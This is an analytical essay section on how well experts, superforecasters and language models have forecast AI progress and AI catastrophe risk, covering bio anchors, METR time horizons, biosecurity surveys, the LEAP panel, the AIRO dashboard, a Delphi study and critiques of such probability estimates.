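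The best-known broad model of AI progress is Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report of 2020. As Epoch AI explains in a guide to the report, it treats computing power as the main bottleneck. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, then worked out when developers would have that much. She measured their resources in "effective compute", which counts both more computation and better algorithms that get more out of it. In a simplified version with constant growth,

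years to wait = log(F / F₀) / log(g),

where F is the effective compute needed, F₀ is the amount available now and g is how many times larger it becomes each year.

Cotra estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI by averaging several guesses based on biology, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. One guess used the computation that a human brain performs. Another used the computation performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution, about 10⁴⁵ operations, compared with about 10²³ to train GPT-3 in 2020. The full model gave a median date of 2053 for transformative AI.

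Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Ajeya Cotra's inputs with what happened. She was close on how fast spending would grow and how fast computing would get cheaper, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the later estimate is 200%. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 she expected. Under the simplified formula, closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would take 22 years at the lower rate and 12 at the higher one. The error about algorithms accounts for roughly three-quarters of the difference between the rates, on a logarithmic scale.

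Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow test than on a general system. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the obvious savings. Her broad model therefore went wrong on a question that needed detailed evidence, and her cautious adjustment increased the error.

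Some critics had seen the weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that an elaborate model could depend on one or two uncertain numbers. He mentioned that research on algorithms was thin, but his main target was the assumption that chips would keep improving. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that the model used single values instead of ranges for important inputs, which made it overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Yudkowsky distrusted the biological guesses and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. No such approach has appeared yet, but he was probably right that the 2050s were too late.

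With corrected inputs, a 2023 successor to the model gives a date of about 2030 instead of 2043. The shift comes partly from growth rates and partly from a new estimate of how much research AI could already automate. We can't score the new date because nobody has built the kind of system it forecasts. Its agreement with current opinion doesn't show that it is right, and F is still a guess.

### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

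METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured in the hours a human expert would need. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the horizon at 80% success from a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The longest such horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

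| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On 8 May METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the rise that experts expected by December had already happened. Because the forecasts are for the longest horizon reached, the public's median is certain to be too low, and the other two medians will also be too low unless progress nearly stops.

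The experts' answers also fit together badly. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December means doubling about every seven months. Going from there to 8 hours in 2030 means doubling only about every two and a half to three years. A few experts may have had a reason to expect such a sharp slowdown. It seems more likely that people picked each number separately, as the researchers in Grace's surveys apparently did. (The calculation combines two medians, so individual panellists may have been more consistent.)

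People who work on these measurements have also underestimated AI progress. On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for the year. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative. Early in the year, a Wharton team fitted a curve to METR's results and concluded that progress would soon level off, but the next model released was well above the curve, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*.

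A single estimate is still weak evidence of a change in pace. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours for 50% success, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. The horizon also depends on the success rate chosen. The Decoder reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%.

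The choice of tasks may matter even more. A researcher at Redwood Research had expected the 50% horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the ratio at about twenty. By contrast, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the horizon on real research work is far shorter than METR's trend implies, and that the gap is widening. Both can be right, since real work often has unclear goals and no quick test of success. A forecaster who predicted METR's number perfectly could still be badly wrong about what AI can do in a company.

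### Two forecasts about biological weapons

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. This implies a likelihood ratio of about 5.

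Most participants, who were experts in the subject, thought AI would not reach this level until after 2030. The institute and the research group SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, more than five years earlier than those experts expected.

The risk is not necessarily 1.5% now, because the test measures knowledge, and making a virus also takes practical skill. The experts also considered a scenario in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. They put the risk at 1.25% in that scenario, but at only 0.4% if companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

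In a randomised trial, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use language models from mid-2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks.

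| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time most forecasters overestimated the models. The virologists were furthest off, even about novices without AI, perhaps because routine laboratory work no longer looks difficult to them. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. The trial was also small. About four of the 77 people in the group with language models succeeded, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%. That range excludes the median forecast of 27%, but the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from the models.

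Before seeing the trial's result, these respondents gave a median of 0.3% for an outbreak in 2028, the same as the experts in the earlier survey. Yet o3 had by then matched the virologists, which the earlier experts had said would raise the risk fivefold. The two surveys asked different people, and the second also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so the respondents weren't necessarily inconsistent. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that forecasters will update as their conditional forecasts imply. After learning the trial's result, the respondents lowered their median to 0.2%. They said that a future trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it would raise the figure to 0.7%.

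### Whether AI is an exception

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly". He argues that methods that work in other fields seem to fail on AI, because the best human and automated forecasters underestimate it every year. His example is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, which mathematicians have yet to validate.

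One such event is weak evidence, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) gives a longer and more persuasive list. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it scored 40% in 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Both groups in the 2022 tournament had also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

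AI progress has surprised even people close to the evidence. In November 2026 METR reported on a review of Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the review found that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR warned that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

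Nearly all of these misses stem from the same period of fast progress, so they are not independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between it and the older trend. That is sensible hedging, but if the faster trend continues, it produces errors in the same direction on every question. AI Digest's respondents, mostly readers interested in AI, got FrontierMath almost exactly right for 2025, which suggests that ordinary extrapolation could work for someone who trusted the recent trend.

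Forecasters also expect trends outside AI to flatten too early. Astral Codex Ten gives the examples of solar power, whose growth official forecasters kept expecting to level off, and falling birth rates, which the United Nations kept expecting to stabilise. "Anomaly" therefore seems too strong a word for the AI forecasts, because the evidence fits a familiar error made about an unusually fast trend.

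Predictions of what AI would achieve in the world have a very different record. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) begins with Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who said in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists eleven prominent forecasts, five of them settled by September. The forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The other four failed, including claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

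Neither record gives a fair hit rate, because the archive lists only predictions that have failed or are still open, and the ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be extreme. Todd discusses forecasts that mostly erred the other way. He thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

The two records also cover different questions. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast test scores and revenue would grow, while the famous failures were predictions of machines that match people in general or replace whole occupations. Todd and most other panellists correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output or employment by now. "No change" was a good forecast for those questions, as it was for public concern in 2025. Marcus's claim in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled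 humanity* that predictions of imminent human-level AI have been far off and Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI can therefore both be factually correct.

### From faster progress to rare harm

In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the prediction that AI will improve quickly from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks events have clearly supported only the first. An argument for catastrophe needs steps beyond both.

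Carlsmith gave 65% to the first of his six premises, that people will be able to build powerful planning systems by 2070. Fast progress bears mainly on this premise, and becoming certain of it would raise his estimate of catastrophe from 5.1% to 7.8%. The same certainty would raise the estimate of the superforecasters who reviewed his report from 0.21%, the product of their final medians, to 0.26%. Both sides could have been completely wrong about the speed of progress and still disagree nearly as much, because they disagree mostly about whether people will prevent or contain the damage.

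A benchmark result helps us choose between forecasters only if they gave it different probabilities. Suppose two people each gave a result a 90% chance, but one puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and the other at 0.1%. If the result arrives, the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1, so the result gives no reason to trust one more than the other about catastrophe. It would count against a third person who had dismissed the risk only because they expected AI to improve slowly.

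In their biological forecasts, experts underestimated how quickly models would gain knowledge and overestimated how quickly novices would be able to use it. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that experts underestimate the danger, and someone who saw only the second might have concluded that they overestimate it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that an attack requires more than knowledge. An attacker also needs materials, a motive and a way to avoid detection, and neither the virology test nor the trial measured those.

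Fast progress can still affect the later steps indirectly. It gives governments and companies less time to build safeguards, which would make harm more likely, but it may also alarm them into acting sooner. Repeated surprises should make forecasters less sure of their models of AI, which matters most for those who give catastrophe an extremely low or high probability.

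## Current estimates of AI catastrophe from expert panels and language models

Researchers now ask a standing panel of experts for the probability of an AI catastrophe about once a year, and ask language models every week. Recent estimates for the years to 2030 range from below 0.1% to above 20%. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers count as a catastrophe and what they tell forecasters to assume about AI progress.

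### What the expert panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives the experts' answers assuming either slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, or rapid progress, in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then.

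The experts' overall medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which also introduced the language models' forecasts. The table also includes the medians that Hadshar reported for superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, which used the same 10% threshold.

| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
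| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters in 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Language models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Rapid progress multiplies the experts' estimate by five for 2050 and 2100, and by about 12 for 2030. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the 2050 figures would imply that experts give rapid progress a 25% chance, since 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. Learning which was the case would then change their forecast by 1.5 percentage points on average, which is a lot for a forecast of 2%. (This is rough, because progress could also be moderate and the medians come from different people.)

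Worried and unworried forecasters agreed that faster AI progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. These are broad causal arguments, and a new test result for a particular model would hardly affect them.

The experts' estimate of the risk from causes other than AI barely depends on AI progress. If progress is rapid, they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. Their overall forecasts are 10% from any cause and 5% from AI, so the difference is five percentage points in both cases. But some forecasters thought that separating AI from other causes was artificial, because AI is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe.

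Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about smaller disasters, giving a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% from experts and 35% from the public. The causes forecasters mentioned most were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The superforecasters' low estimates in 2022 therefore don't show that they generally expect AI to be harmless.

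The experts' 5% for 2100 is less than half the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, even though AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected. The lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the two panels consist of different people, and many of the 2022 experts had ties to a movement that regards AI as a leading danger. The median also hides a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from the uncertainty that individual experts expressed.

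### Forecasts from four language models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts by language models. It uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. No more than one model can come from each family. At launch the four were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads sources, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and a list of key sources. The published forecast is the median of the four.

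For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. That median is the average of the middle two forecasts, so both must lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three models therefore roughly agreed, while Opus 5 gave a much lower figure. The models come from two companies and probably share much of their training data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters.

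The models' forecasts of AI catastrophe are higher than those of LEAP's experts, but the two groups' forecasts of other catastrophes are similar. Subtracting the AI forecast for 2050 from the forecast for all catastrophes leaves 2.5 percentage points for the models and 2.2 for the experts. The two groups also differ on timing. The experts' medians imply a fairly steady risk of 0.06% to 0.09% a year this century. The models' forecast for the next 12 months is only 0.01%, but their later forecasts imply a risk of about 0.3% a year between 2030 and 2050, and half that afterwards.

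The models may not have reached these numbers independently of human forecasters. Their 12.3% for 2100 is almost the same as the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, which is easy to find online. This could be a coincidence, and the models' lists of sources might show whether they used the experts' figure.

AIRO also examines how the risk depends on AI progress. In September the models' median forecast for the highest score on the Epoch index six months later was 176. Each model then assumed a higher score, which it had given only a 25% chance of being exceeded. This raised the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 from 0.47% to about 0.67%, a factor of 1.42. The increase is much smaller than the experts' increase from slow to rapid progress, but the models also assumed a much smaller change, half a year of somewhat faster improvement.

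We don't know how much to trust such conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that language models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what faster progress causes. For example, scores might rise faster in a world where companies are also more reckless, and the recklessness could account for part of the extra risk. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see how the outcomes differ.

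### What parity with superforecasters covers

The best argument for taking the models' forecasts seriously is their record on ordinary questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Half of the benchmark's questions are about data series such as share prices, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, divides a question into smaller ones, retrieves recent news and combines the answers of several models.

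If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to one side 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were 14% to 16%. These results are compatible with equal accuracy but don't prove it, and the institute says they fit parity better than superiority.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes even that. Its post *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts come from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters hardly updated their answers and worked largely alone, though they normally do better in teams. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many superforecasters say that AI does well where data are plentiful but struggles with geopolitical questions where data are sparse. A separate review, *AI forecasting in 2026*,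 finds that nobody has tested the claims of parity rigorously enough to rule out statistical noise or leakage of information from after the forecast date.

Forecasters on the benchmark also see a recent market price for each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, compares 527 entries with that price. It finds that 442 did significantly worse than the price and none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The table shows scores on the benchmark's own index, where higher is better.

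| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Answering 50% every time | 50 |
| The institute's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the baseline models did little better than guessing. AIRO's models are newer and can search the web, so they may do considerably better, but they have no comparable price to start from when they forecast a catastrophe in 2100. Most of them also did not achieve the parity result themselves, since AIRO uses general models, which Alexander estimates are about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems.

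Even if AIRO's models were as accurate as superforecasters on ordinary questions, their catastrophe forecasts would still be unvalidated, because the superforecasters' own catastrophe forecasts are unvalidated. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-range risks. Equal accuracy on ordinary questions also would not settle how likely catastrophe is, since the models' estimate for 2050 is 6%, eight times what superforecasters gave in 2022.

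A benchmark of ordinary questions could hardly reveal such a difference. If one question in a hundred concerned a rare disaster that didn't happen, answering 6% instead of 0.73% on those questions would worsen the average Brier score by less than 0.00004. The gap between Cassi's system and the superforecasters on market questions is more than a hundred times larger, and even that is too small to be significant.

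### The Delphi study's higher numbers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, reported far more alarming figures. The researchers surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons after each round and can revise their own. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

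The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments continued their existing practices. They gave lower figures for a scenario in which companies and governments also took pragmatic, cost-effective measures against AI risks.

| Risk | Existing practices | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
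| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The highest figure is about 70 times LEAP's 0.3% for all AI-caused catastrophes by 2030. But the Delphi study counted more than a million deaths as catastrophic, while 10% of humanity is about 800 million people. It also counted losses of more than $100 billion and civilisation-scale harms to things like democracy or privacy.

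LEAP's experts gave much higher estimates when the threshold for harm was lower. They gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 and, if it happened, a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. This implies about a 16% chance by 2031, roughly 50 times the panel's estimate for the deaths of a tenth of humanity. The difference in thresholds could therefore explain most of the 70-fold gap.

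It can't easily explain all of it. Any single event that killed a million people or cost over $100 billion would also meet LEAP's lower threshold, so the Delphi figure for such events should be below 16%. The 21.5% figure is also for only one of the 24 risks. The chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe must be at least as high as the chance for the most likely one. It could be much higher, but the probabilities shouldn't be added up, because the risks overlap and have common causes. If 18 risks of 10% each were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against such conclusions because they never asked about the combined probability.

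Several other differences probably contribute:

- LEAP's question concerned a single event, but the Delphi experts may have added up losses over five years. LEAP's experts expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even with slow AI progress. At that rate the total would pass $100 billion by 2029, though AI would cause only part of it.
- The Delphi figures are averages, and a few very worried people can raise an average far above the median. Even among the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, the average at the start was about five times the median.
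- Someone with no idea how to divide 100 points among five levels might give each level 20, which is close to the highest Delphi figures. Experiments with fault trees found that the categories on a list strongly affect how people divide probability.
- Some experts volunteered for the Delphi study, and all of them rated only risks in their own field, which may worry them more than other risks do.

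The estimates also depend on the assumption about existing practices. With pragmatic measures, the highest single estimate falls to 12%, which no longer conflicts with LEAP's 16%.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, says that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. But Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures summarise expert beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. A government that used such figures to trigger mandatory rules would be relying on them more than the study can justify.

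### The objection to all such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who found the errors in published forecasts of civil war, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that this problem affects every estimate of existential risk from AI. They reissued the essay in 2026, adding in a preface that the newer estimates are no more rigorous. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP. But they think a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic of a probability, and that none works for existential risk from AI.

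Induction, which estimates a probability from past cases, fails for human extinction by AI because there is no suitable reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the suitability of a reference class is a matter of degree. Past tosses are an excellent guide to a coin, and past accidents are a good enough guide for car insurers, whose estimates might vary by 20% with the choice of data. Political events are harder to estimate this way, and human extinction by AI is harder still. They think that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent machines or lose control of them.

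Past cases can't supply a precise figure, since estimates for an unprecedented disaster can change several hundredfold with the choice of reference class. This problem applies to an estimate of 0.01% as well as to one of 10%. Past cases can still inform parts of the question, such as how often governments have acted on warnings about a new technology.

Deduction means calculating a probability from a model of how the world works, and it fails for AI catastrophe because there is no reliable theory to base the model on. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate what deduction requires with a story in which Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds. He can be exact because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts for a hidden jewel, and the rest of the man's behaviour is predictable. Scientists can calculate asteroid risk in a similar way, with the help of past observations,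 because an asteroid is a purely physical system.

This part of the objection is strong. Carlsmith sets out his argument as a deduction from six premises, but no theory supplies their probabilities, so his reviewers could reach very different overall estimates. A model can still be useful when its overall estimate is unreliable. The 1975 reactor study, for example, identified weak points even though its estimate of the overall risk was doubtful.

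Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the American government ask insurers to price severe AI scenarios, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. This could help make up for the lack of past cases by producing useful estimates of damage. In the car bomb exercise, however, insurers estimated what they would lose if the attack happened, not whether it would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can make the second kind of estimate for an AI disaster.

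That leaves subjective judgement. They argue that a number has no authority by itself and may be only a guess that looks like the result of a tested method. The evidence mostly supports them. The public's estimate of extinction depended enormously on how researchers asked the question, and good short-range forecasters disagree about long-range risks. But some subjective forecasts can be partly tested within a year or so, such as a forecast for 2027 or of how some event in 2027 would change a later forecast.

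Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government must be able to justify its actions, and should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Restricting the release of open models, for example, would burden people who might never accept the forecast behind the restriction. This is a good reason to demand more than a number before adopting a burdensome policy. But leaving a technology unrestricted can also impose a risk on people who never accepted that it was safe, so the principle doesn't clearly favour inaction.

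### Disagreements and early signs

Defenders of these forecasts reply that people will make claims about the risk anyway, and that numbers make those claims clearer. One person who calls a risk "negligible" may mean 1%, and another may mean one in a million. Estimates for related questions can also show why people disagree. Suppose one person puts the risk at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Both might say that an AI-enabled attack on the power grid would make them more worried. But the first might raise their estimate a thousandfold, while the second might barely change theirs because they already expected such an attack.

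Changes in a forecast can also give early warning. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. But that question had a near deadline and a stream of relevant news. A change in the forecast for 2100 might reflect new evidence, but it might also reflect a change in the panel's membership or, for AIRO, the replacement of one model by another.

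Conditional forecasts are probably a better source of early signs, because forecasters say in advance which events should worry them. The biosecurity experts in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* did this for several language model abilities, and researchers could then test models for one of them. LEAP has a similar question about how governments respond to danger, and experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

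Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count toward the official result because Anthropic had already released both models, but it is relevant to the disagreement about whether governments will act before a disaster becomes very large.

These uses don't depend on believing that the risk by 2050 is 2% or 6%, as long as forecasters would actually update the way they say they would. The biosecurity surveys give some reason to doubt that they would.

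### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. He proposes asking experts for more than one number, using Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics for combining incomplete evidence. In this theory, "belief" measures the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and "plausibility" is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

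Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, or 17%. At most four sides could have one, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6, or 67%. If you assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3. The gap between 17% and 67% comes from not knowing what is on the hidden sides, and it would disappear if you looked at them.

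Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then

belief = C, plausibility = C + I, probability = C / (C + N).

An expert who puts the risk by 2100 at 5%, like the median expert in LEAP, might mean [0.05, 0.95, 0]. The third number, ignorance, is zero, so belief, plausibility and probability are all 5%. A second expert, with almost no evidence either way, might mean [0.001, 0.019, 0.98], which also gives a probability of 5%, but with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 98.1%. A policymaker might reasonably be more willing to pay for research after hearing from the second expert than from the first.

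Lohn applies this to the starting medians of 0.1% and 25% in the adversarial collaboration. The sceptics could hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would then see equally strong evidence for catastrophe, and the 250-fold gap would come entirely from their different assessments of the evidence against it. This is only a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked the participants these questions. Lohn thinks the groups' written reasons suggest that they also differed in belief.

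The example also depends on how ignorance is converted into a probability. Lohn's formula leaves ignorance out. Another common rule splits it equally between the two outcomes, which would give the sceptics a probability of 25% and the concerned group 50%. The same evidence would produce a twofold gap instead of a 250-fold one.

Combining experts' estimates raises a similar difficulty. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If they are undecided about the rest, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%, because each adds evidence for it and neither has any against it. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, the combined belief is 3% or 4.2%, depending on the rule for handling their conflict. The same two estimates of catastrophe can therefore produce results that differ about tenfold.

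Lohn acknowledges that the combination rules can give strange results, and that experts may be less accurate with belief and plausibility because they have less practice with them. His more modest recommendation avoids most of these problems. Policymakers would still ask for a probability, but would also ask separately how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it. The answers would still be subjective, but they would help distinguish an expert who has good evidence for a low risk from one who has hardly any evidence.
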